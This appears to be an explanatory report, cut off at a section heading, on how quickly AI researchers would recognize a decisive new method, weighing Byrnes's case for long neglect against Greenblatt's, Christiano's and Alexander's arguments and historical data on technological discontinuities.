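# Would AI researchers recognize a decisive advance quickly, or only years later?

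## What it means for a field to notice an advance

Some of the methods behind today's AI were published decades before most researchers used them, while others spread within months. How quickly researchers would notice the next important method depends on how they behave, what counts as noticing, and which dates one compares.

### How researchers build and measure a model

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of thousands, millions or billions of neurons arranged in layers. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a neuron as a mathematical function whose output depends on a weighted average of its inputs. The weights, also called parameters, set how strongly each neuron affects the ones after it.

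A network for reading handwritten digits takes the brightness of every pixel as input and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. Engineers start with random weights on its connections, so the first answers are worthless. They run the network on example images, strengthening the connections that push it toward the right answer and weakening those that push it toward a wrong one. Backpropagation works out which way to change each weight. Working back one layer at a time from the last, it estimates whether a slightly higher weight on each connection would have improved the answer. Each change is tiny, so the network needs a very large number of them to become accurate.

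Language models learn in much the same way, by predicting the next piece of a text. Their average error at this task is called the pretraining loss. Pretraining, the first stage of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). A large part of the second stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good outputs, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem.

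Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error, or loss, from its training compute, size or data. A common form is L = L₀ + a/Cᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the training compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are numbers that researchers fit to past training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would shrink the gap between the loss and its floor by about 11%. Because the gains are small and steady, a company can estimate how much a large training run will lower the loss before paying for it.

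Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they compare systems, to learn what a model can do for people, because a low loss does not show this. A dataset becomes a benchmark through use. According to Understanding AI, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li built a collection of 9,000 labeled images called Caltech 101, which became a benchmark for computer vision when other researchers began comparing their results on it.

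Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train models at or near the best level in the world. They also raise the money, test the models and sell access to them. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organizations try. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, study and modify.

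### Methods, capabilities and decisive advances

A method is a way of building or training AI, such as backpropagation. A capability is something a finished system can do, such as reading the amount on a bank check. The two are easy to confuse because the public often first sees a new method through a surprising capability.

One way to see the difference is to compare how much training compute developers need to reach the same capability. A better method requires less, which is how Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines progress in AI software. For example, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at about 2.8 million chip hours, against 30.8 million for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on more powerful chips. It attributes the reduction to several design changes. These figures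 exclude earlier experiments, so the full reduction in compute is harder to know. Choosing better training data is also part of the method and can reduce the compute needed.

Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage over the older method grows with training compute. Epoch AI reports an experiment comparing the Transformer, the network design behind most current models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A researcher who tests such a method on a small machine will see a smaller advantage than a company would get with more compute.

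Capability can also rise without any improvement in pretraining, the first stage of training, so anyone watching pretraining loss alone would miss the gain. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the supporting figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet o1 scored 142.5 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. Open-weight models show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models of equal pretraining quality and estimated that their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

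A trained model may also have latent capabilities, which are things it can do that nobody has yet drawn out. Giving a model more computing time to work through a problem is one way to draw them out, so people may not discover everything a model can do until after its release.

In this report, a decisive advance is a new method or system that changes what AI can do enough to change who leads or which risks are present. A method that let a second-rank company overtake the frontier labs would qualify, and so would a system that gave novices real help in making a biological weapon, even if the ranking of companies stayed the same. A trick that cut every lab's costs by a tenth would not qualify. Because the definition depends on consequences, researchers can read about a result on the day it appears and understand it without realizing that it is decisive.

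### The chain of dates

An advance usually goes through five events on the way to general recognition. The idea date is when someone first describes the method. The demonstration date is when someone first shows that it beats the alternatives on a task people care about. Specialists in that task then accept the result. The adoption date is when most of the relevant field first uses the method, and at some point governments and the public notice too. These events can happen out of order, as when a company launches a product that millions of people try before outside specialists know how it works.

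An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of dates.

| Date | Invented event | Time since the idea | Time since the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | A small group publishes the method | – | – |
| July 2018 | A system built with it beats every rival on an important task | 18½ years | – |
| November 2018 | Most specialists in that task accept the result | almost 19 years | 4 months |
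| January 2020 | Most of the field uses the method | 20 years | 18 months |
| July 2022 | A government issues its first rules on such systems | 22½ years | 4 years |

The same dates could support a criticism that the field ignored this method for 20 years or a defense that it took the method up in 18 months. From here on, "recognition lag" means the time from the demonstration date to the adoption date, which is 18 months in this example. The 18½ years before the demonstration are a separate quantity. The field may have neglected the method during those years, or no available computer may have been able to make it work, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

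The same confusion exists in medicine, where people often repeat that research takes 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found three that had arrived at 17 years by measuring different stretches of the process. One measured the time from original research to use in practice, another followed generations of published papers on newborn care, and the third measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, so their agreement was close to a coincidence. The first figure was a sum of averages from separate studies, and Morris and colleagues calculated that allowing for the spread in just one of them widened the estimate to between 17 and 23 years. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* later compared the 17-year figure with the prospect of a vaccine in 17 months. That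 comparison also depends on where one starts counting, since work on the underlying vaccine technology began long before the disease appeared.

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, tried to fix the problem by first agreeing on which events to date. They gathered nearly 200 possible markers and cut them to 11, preferring events that had a clear date, mattered to the timeline and left a record that others could find. Most of the 11 are precise, such as the day a researcher submits a proposal or a regulator approves a treatment. The last is the point at which a treatment becomes standard practice, which they note will vary by treatment, and adoption is similarly hard to date in AI.

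### Marks of noticing

Nobody can directly observe opinion change across a whole field, so researchers look for traces. Citations are the easiest to count, but they accumulate slowly. Morris and colleagues describe a study of statistical techniques in medicine in which papers on new techniques took four to six years to collect 25 citations, while an expository article could collect 500 over the same period. Citations accumulate faster in AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives an average of about 700 days for AI papers to reach 25 citations, down from 1,150. That average covers only papers that reached 25, so it leaves out neglected ones. Bibliometricians call a paper that draws few citations for years and then a great many a sleeping beauty, and the average would omit such a paper during the years when it was rarely cited.

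More elaborate citation measures can be slower still. In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) point out that a widely used index of disruptive papers needs five years of later citations, so it could not register the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer until 2022. As an alternative, they had a language model read abstracts and judge whether each paper relied on recurrent networks, the older family of designs that includes the LSTM. The share of papers that did was at its peak when it crossed their threshold in early 2016, about six years before the index could have registered the Transformer, but also before the Transformer existed. The method quickly picks up a change in what researchers assume, but it does not date when anyone noticed the Transformer.

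Use in new systems is a closer measure of adoption. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues found recurrent models in 43% of papers in 2016 and 7% in 2022, while Transformers rose from zero to 47%. If adoption required a strict majority of those papers, it would still not have happened by 2022, a conclusion few people in the field would accept. Searching for the method's name is also a poor measure, because only about a quarter of the abstracts that had moved away from recurrence contained the word "transformer".

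The larger gap is unpublished use. Kaplan remarks that labs rarely share data such as their loss curves, and Bengio and colleagues note how little outsiders know about systems that companies use only internally. Even invited inspectors can't always share what they learn. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and it reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. A frontier lab could therefore use a method daily, and a few outsiders could know about it, without the method appearing in any public count.

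Investment can be an earlier sign of recognition. Within months of a neural network's clear win in a 2012 image-recognition contest, Google paid $44 million for the company its makers had formed. Investors had been much less perceptive about CUDA, the Nvidia software that made the winning network practical to train. Nvidia released it in late 2006, and by the end of 2008 the company's shares had lost 70% of their value, according to Understanding AI. The financial crisis surely caused part of that fall. Investment is an imperfect measure because prices and purchases depend on much besides opinions of a method, and investors also fund ideas that fail.

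Official action, such as a law or a formal review, has a precise date. It shows that somebody with power took an interest, though often in a product that had made the news rather than in the underlying method. Rules can also come before the advance they concern. Twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which typically commit a company to certain precautions if its models reach a stated level of capability. Such a level is an example of a governance trigger, a measurable condition in company policy or law that sets off a duty, a review or a restriction once it is met. The existence of a trigger shows that people expected an advance, but not whether they would recognize it when it arrived.

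### Why the length of the lag matters

People have to notice AI progress before they can react to it, and the situation changes while they haven't. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while officials who wait for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. The longer an advance goes unrecognized, the more of that waiting happens without anyone having chosen it. Epoch AI judges that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several times over each year, perhaps tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If it falls threefold a year, a regulator who learns of a dangerous new capability three months after its demonstration faces roughly the same companies that could have built it at the start, because the compute required has fallen by only about a quarter. After 18 months,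 the compute required has fallen to less than a fifth of the original amount, and many more organizations can afford it.

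## The case that a decisive advance could be overlooked for years

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the most detailed case for a long period of neglect. Byrnes, who studies the human brain for clues to how future AI will learn, expects the next decisive advance to be a method quite unlike the ones behind today's language models. He thinks the method will have almost nothing to show until it is nearly finished, so researchers would neglect it for years before it is demonstrated, rather than ignore a proven success. Very little time would remain after the demonstration.

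### Byrnes's premises

Byrnes claims that a learning algorithm simpler and more powerful than language models exists, and that nobody has found it yet. His evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex, its folded outer layer, as about 100 million copies of much the same unit, all running more or less one learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with survival on the savannah. In Byrnes's view, language models lack this kind of algorithm, and their developers make up for it with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. He doubts that any language model will ever found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without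 human help.

He thinks the people most likely to find the missing algorithm are researchers who experiment with toy models, programs too small to be useful, and post their work on public research archives such as arXiv. Dozens of contradictory theories of the cortex already exist, and the simulations based on them have no modern practical use. If one of these theories were nearly right, the paper describing it might look much like the rest.

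Byrnes also guesses that training a system to human level would take something like one gaming graphics card and about a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth would be roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP. In practice, he expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-center chips and finish training in a couple of weeks. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could afford that, and they would have little need for early revenue to buy more computing.

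Finally, Byrnes estimates that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work separate the point at which the method seems irrelevant from superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. His upper limit in calendar time is two years, in which fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work. At the lower limit, a single training run would be enough, perhaps within a week. By contrast, he reads AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, as requiring millions of person-years to cross the same gap. He thinks the new method is "probably 5 to 25 years" away but admits that nobody knows.

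### Why the early version would look unimportant

The argument depends mostly on the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, which Byrnes defends by contrasting how systems learn. Language models learn by imitating human text. Even a weak one is soon useful because it can repeat what people have already written, but going beyond existing human knowledge is harder. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Byrnes says it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get it far beyond. He can think of no obstacle that would keep a brain-like system from superintelligence for long once it could do impressive intellectual work.

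Language models can already do a great deal, and a new method will struggle to attract attention or money until it does something they can't. Each improvement in language models therefore makes an unfinished rival easier to dismiss.

Byrnes compares the decisive method to probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that wins on a few benchmarks, has some niche commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters, and interests few other people. He expects the method to have about the same standing very shortly before it leads to superintelligence. Its developers might never release an early version, because an engineer who could prepare one for customers could instead spend that time making the system much better. If he is right, safety researchers have to prepare while the method still looks irrelevant, since two years or less would remain once it looked important.

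### Money without conviction

The researchers Byrnes has in mind have conviction but little money. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, describes organizations with the opposite problem. He asks why OpenAI, and not one of its richer rivals, built GPT-3, the language model it announced in May 2020. The design was already two years old, and OpenAI mainly made the model 117 times as large as its predecessor. Google Brain and DeepMind, Google's two AI laboratories at the time, had the hardware, budgets and people, but Branwen argues that they lacked "the courage of their convictions". DeepMind expected to reproduce the brain's abilities piece by piece, so a large bet on size alone made little sense to its researchers. OpenAI could not have won with DeepMind's approach and had less to lose by betting on size.

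Branwen quotes a similar account of the earlier rise of neural networks from Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. Sutskever said that the ideas already existed, and that researchers needed data, computing power and the conviction that the combination would work. People with conviction often could not get the computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1998 that powerful enough supercomputers would exist long before AI researchers were allowed to use them, because other sciences had priority. The network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest ran on two gaming cards with a list price of $500 each, which a graduate student could obtain.

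Branwen's *Timing Technology* extends the argument to inventions in general. Most successful ideas have a string of failures behind them. Each failure discourages the next attempt, so people may have stopped trying by the time better components would let the idea work. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus, said that someone could have built its headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but "nobody was paying attention". Jaron Lanier, who worked on virtual reality decades earlier, blamed the delay on the cost of sensors, displays and batteries. Both could be right, since cost could explain the decades before 2007 and inattention the years after. Branwen suggests that investors retry a promising failure at growing intervals, such as 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 years. Even on that schedule, an idea that became workable just after a failed attempt could sit unused for a decade.

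GPT-3 is weaker evidence for a delay of years. In late October 2020, five months after the announcement, Branwen noted that no other lab had produced a comparable model even a tenth of its size. But five months is little time to plan and train one, and in a note added in 2025 Branwen answered "Roughly, yes" to the essay's question about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race. Today's frontier labs have money and conviction, but their conviction is about language models, which could make them slow to look elsewhere. Byrnes says nearly everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind expects a smooth path from language models to superintelligence.

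### No agreed alarm

People may also see an advance but disagree about what it means. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, introduced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

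The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the rate fell to 10%. Yudkowsky thinks people try to look calm while checking how others react, and see only other people trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

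Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would do this for AI. Most researchers judge progress by what they themselves know how to build, but it depends on what the leading project knows. Even the leaders can misjudge how close they are. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Successes are also easy to explain away. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers could conclude that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than it had looked. Yudkowsky warned that people who wait for certainty will, in the average case, "not act at all until after it's essentially over".

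This argument mostly concerns the last step in recognition, when governments and the public respond. Researchers could adopt a method within weeks and still argue for years about whether it was dangerous. The prediction is also hard to refute, because somebody in a field of any size will always disagree.

### Would partial versions show their value first?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most developed reply to Byrnes. He expects people to build weaker versions of any new method first, combine them with language models, and run them on far more computing than the finished version needs. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone with a much bigger cluster would have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research, and the field would be unlikely to overlook it.

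Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team, with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips, will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks and before any richer group builds powerful AI. That is narrower than Byrnes's claim, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance to a milder surprise, in which a sudden jump before AI can fully automate AI research is worth at least two years of ordinary progress. He thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate that possibility.

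The two also disagree about board games. Greenblatt notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and estimates that going from a skilled human's level to far above the best humans would take 30 to 300 times as much computing. Byrnes answers that today's language models resemble the older Go programs, which played fairly well before AlphaGo and its successors overtook them. Greenblatt replies that this comparison suggests a different future from the one Byrnes predicts. In that future, language models would already have automated a good deal of human work, and a new kind of AI would need a year or two and a vast amount of computing to beat the best people.

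Another reply is that evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so if the brain's algorithm combines, say, 20 innovations, a system with half of them should already be worth something. Byrnes accepts that partial versions will exist but expects them to do nothing that language models can't do already. Someone else in the discussion points out that a person who copies a modern steam engine part by part may get no motion until the last part is in place, even though engineers developed the engine gradually.

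The steam-engine point supports Byrnes's argument only if researchers copy the brain. A method developed some other way would probably improve in steps, and frontier labs would have good reason to add the useful ones to their own models. Byrnes's argument depends on the new method combining poorly with language models, which he supports with an intuition. He says that a person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, and that a built-in habit of repeating such remarks would interfere with understanding. Greenblatt thinks developers would still find some way to use human data.

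### How simple and how cheap?

Several alternatives to the Transformer, such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match it without substantially exceeding it. One critic therefore doubts that any powerful idea is missing, and suggests that such different designs may perform about equally because computing and data limit them all. One reply is that the limit may instead come from the training method they share. The designs process text differently, but developers train them in much the same way, so their similar results are weak evidence of how a system that learns differently would perform.

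Others question whether the brain's algorithm is simple. Greenblatt thinks it is probably far more complex than a language model's, even counting only the parts that matter for learning. A commenter who has modeled the basal ganglia, structures deep beneath the cortex, suspects that the cortex does roughly what a Transformer does and that language models lack a counterpart to the deeper structures. If so, the decisive advance would be an addition to a language model, and frontier labs would be well placed to spot it. Even a simple idea can take years to develop. Greenblatt says a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, which still took many years of research.

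The claim about cheap computing holds up better, at least for the finished method. One reply estimates that a human brain does very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computing in a lifetime, about 15 times Byrnes's figure. It puts the cost of that much computing at $200,000, falling to perhaps $30,000 within five years. So Byrnes could be wrong by a factor of ten and a small company could still pay for the final run. But Greenblatt expects the new method to go through an early stage when it is something like a thousand times less efficient than the brain. At the same prices, training such a version would cost about $200 million, which only a frontier lab or a similarly rich organization could afford. Whether the advance starts out in obscurity therefore depends on whether its inventors make it efficient before it produces impressive results.

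### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Byrnes expects the objection that someone would already have found a better method if one existed. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive in a sudden leap that could have happened years earlier, though he offers wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to how often prime numbers occur, which was still unproved when he wrote in June 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He argues that even billions of dollars might not have been enough to get it proved, and that the proof could still turn out to be simple.

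On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

The proof supports Byrnes's narrow point. A solution existed for 167 years without anyone finding it, despite the fame and money on offer, so failing to find something is weak evidence that it does not exist. Alpöge also describes the proof as descended from an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem decades earlier.

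The way the proof was found is evidence against the rest of Byrnes's view. Companies did spend billions, though on AI in general, and the problem was solved 17 months after he wrote. Byrnes had expected language models to remain productivity tools, like search engines, and never become autonomous researchers. Alpöge supplied the initial direction but says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. This makes it more likely that language models will help find the next method inside a frontier lab. People there with money and conviction would see it first, though outsiders might still hear of it late.

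So far the proof is also a poor example of a hard problem with a simple answer. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read passed 250,000 pages, although Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly. Mathematicians could also accept this proof within a day because a computer can check it, whereas no program can check whether a toy model will grow into a decisive advance.

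The episode gives more support to Yudkowsky's argument. The news spread at once, and by November 23 it had appeared in Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) and in a journal item, The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026). Yudkowsky, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), called the Riemann Hypothesis the problem most often named in advance as a warning sign. He added that people could no longer suppose AI was just solving famous problems that happened to be easy. Yet Williams still thought the proof could mean either that superintelligence is close or that AI has a talent for mathematics and coding that does not extend much further.

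Few people had seen the proof coming. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that a panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. A hint came in August, when Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had produced a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. That was a fair description of the August result, but the proof arrived three months later.

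## The case that it would be noticed within months

Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes builds on an older argument by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks heavy investment makes progress gradual. In Christiano's view, a new method usually starts worse than existing ones and then visibly catches up. Competitors have good reason to watch for this, so they would recognize a decisive advance within months of its demonstration, and many would have expected it.

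### Many searchers and weak first versions

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated Christiano's 2018 essay on this subject. Christiano says that when a technology is obviously valuable, many groups try to improve it and soon use up the easy improvements. He accepts that finding one missing trick can make a failed AI project work, and he expects this to happen all the time, but not at the world's best projects, because their developers have already found such tricks.

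He also expects a slightly worse version to come before any very powerful system. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained a weaker AI that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits. Each weaker version would attract money and imitators, so many companies would already be working on the same kind of technology by the time the decisive version arrived.

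AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, looks like a counterexample because it was so much stronger than earlier programs. Christiano attributes the jump to a large lab taking over from the individual programmers who had set the previous standard, and he thinks it equalled only a few years of ordinary progress. He expected AI research to attract so much money that nobody could easily repeat such a jump, unless spending grew very suddenly, for example from $100 billion over the whole history of AI research to $1 trillion in a single year.

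In the discussion after the debate, Christiano applied the same reasoning to entirely new methods. In a small field, people may ignore a new method until it overtakes the old one, but in a large field, he said, they usually start paying attention and investing well before that, as they did with solar power, digital computers and early cars. Suppose a new method performs a quarter as well as the old one but improves threefold a year, while the old one improves by 50% a year. The new method will catch up in two years, and anyone who plots both can predict when. One participant with a similar view expected at least three years of warning before such a method led to AI that transformed the world.

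Christiano was not certain of any of this. He gave about a 30% chance that the world economy would double in a single year without first doubling over four years, which would be faster than his main forecast. He noted that a private project might put 20 person-years into a method before announcing it, so outsiders would see a sudden jump even if insiders had seen steady progress. He thought such surprises were becoming rarer, but today's frontier labs keep many of their methods secret, so their rivals may get less warning than he expected.

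### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tests whether progress is usually gradual. The researchers measured each jump, or discontinuity, by how many years of progress at the previous rate it delivered at once. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has gained 100 years' worth of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least 10 years, called those of at least 100 years large, and called a jump robust if it clearly broke from a well-established trend.

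A study of 38 trends in about 21 areas found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events, including an Egyptian pyramid, a giant steamship and the George Washington Bridge. The table lists the other seven.

| Event | What it improved | Years of earlier progress gained |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
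| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
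| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, draws two base rates from these results. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or roughly 1% per decade, but such jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The 14% figure is more useful for a decisive advance, because it estimates the chance that AI will cross a particular level of capability in a jump, whenever that happens. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

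The study also gives some support to Christiano's claim that effort smooths progress. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job had two jumps in total, neither large. Developers presumably work hardest on the main job. But six trends is a very small sample, and Grace leaves open whether more effort makes jumps less likely.

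In some cases a careful observer could have seen the jump coming. The Wright brothers' first airplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners. It could not fly far, so it had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic. By 1919, when an airplane could cover the distance, it was about four times as fast as a liner. Someone who tracked the speed and range of airplanes, rather than only the Atlantic record, would have had years of warning.

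Researchers had less warning with superconductors. In 1986 they found an unexpected kind of material that superconducted at around 30 degrees above absolute zero, close to the existing trend. In 1987 a related material worked above 90 degrees. The weaker version came first, as Christiano would expect, but only by a year.

A sudden jump in progress can also speed up recognition because it is hard to miss. New Yorkers held a parade for the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which worked for only about a month. Despite this immediate recognition, the second working cable took another eight years, and Grace attributes most of that delay to a lack of support.

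### What the sample leaves out

The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rates they found are a loose upper limit for similar technologies. But they could also have missed jumps, because some trends had only a short history and they couldn't measure a jump without a record of earlier progress.

That requirement excludes the first appearance of something new. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a scooter brand whose total output goes from zero to one on the first day of production, a jump of infinitely many years. The group treats such cases separately because most of them don't matter. It argues that an important new ability would also produce a jump in some broader measure that people already tracked, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This answer is reasonable for commercial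 technology but weaker for a dangerous capability that nobody sells, because there may be no earlier record to compare it with.

Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI. Computer chess showed no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image recognition, although the researchers had only two years of earlier contest results to compare with the neural network that won in 2012. They estimated that the network was just a few years ahead of the trend, yet its victory changed how the field worked. AI moves so fast that an advance worth two or three years of progress could change which company leads, but it would fall below the study's ten-year threshold. So although the low base rate in the study is good evidence against a jump of a century, it is poor evidence against many of the advances that could be decisive.

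The study also bears on Byrnes's idea that one simple algorithm could produce a sudden leap. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. To accept the idea, it would want strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. AI Impacts had confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress when it called the base rate "extremely low", so that description needs some adjustment after the later count.

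### Would the next method need another five years?

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that AGI need not be far off even if it requires a new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different approach. Many people who doubt that language models will lead to AGI conclude that it must be far off, since researchers would still have to discover and develop a new paradigm. Five years passed between the Transformer in 2017 and ChatGPT, the first big commercial success built on it, but Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up, which companies would not have to repeat. If someone found a new paradigm in 2030, any frontier lab willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

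This is a good reason to expect the next method to spread faster than the five-year figure suggests. That figure measures the time until the public had a product to use. Researchers had begun adopting the Transformer well before then, so the figure overstates how long they took to recognize it. But scaling was only part of the work needed to produce that product. Alexander's list of landmarks includes a separate advance in 2022, when developers used people's ratings of a model's answers to turn language models into chatbots. A new paradigm might need additions of its own, which researchers would have to invent however many chips they owned. Existing chips and software might also suit it badly.

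Alexander expects the labs to look for something new as soon as they need it. Language models still improve as companies spend more on them. If that stopped, he predicts, there would be "a few months of confusion" while the labs tried proposals they already had. One would work, and progress would resume. He gives no past example to support the estimate of a few months. The labs might also take a while to agree that they had hit a limit, since they could mistake it for one disappointing training run.

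### The odds of a new paradigm by 2029

Alexander estimates when the next paradigm will arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. Nine years have passed since the Transformer, so the rule gives even odds of a comparable advance in the next nine years and a 25% chance in the next three.

The arithmetic is correct if today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last advance and the next. There is then a 25% chance that today falls in the final quarter of the gap. If it does, the nine years already past make up at least three quarters of the gap, so the whole gap is at most 12 years long and no more than three years remain. In general, if t years have passed, the chance of an advance within the next s years is s/(t + s), which reaches 25% when s is t/3. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which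 Alexander dates to 2010, that takes 16/3 years, or a little over five.

The three-year figure does not depend much on this formula. If advances came at random at a steady rate, with the same 50% chance of one within nine years, the chance of one within three years would be about 21%. Long-range forecasts differ more, because Lindy's law gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years.

The choice of starting date matters much more. Alexander's list also includes a 2024 advance, when models began to work through problems at length before answering. If it counts as comparable to the Transformer, only two years have passed and the 25% point is eight months away. He also has to assume the past pace is a fair guide. Good ideas may become harder to find, but he expects the growing number of researchers to make up for that, and he thinks help from AI will probably bring the next advance sooner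 than the law predicts.

Even a correct estimate would only give the date of a discovery, which might go unnoticed. The calculation also starts from the last recognized advance. If someone published an equally important method in 2023 and it is still obscure, the nine-year gap that Alexander measures ended that year.

### Crowding onto one approach

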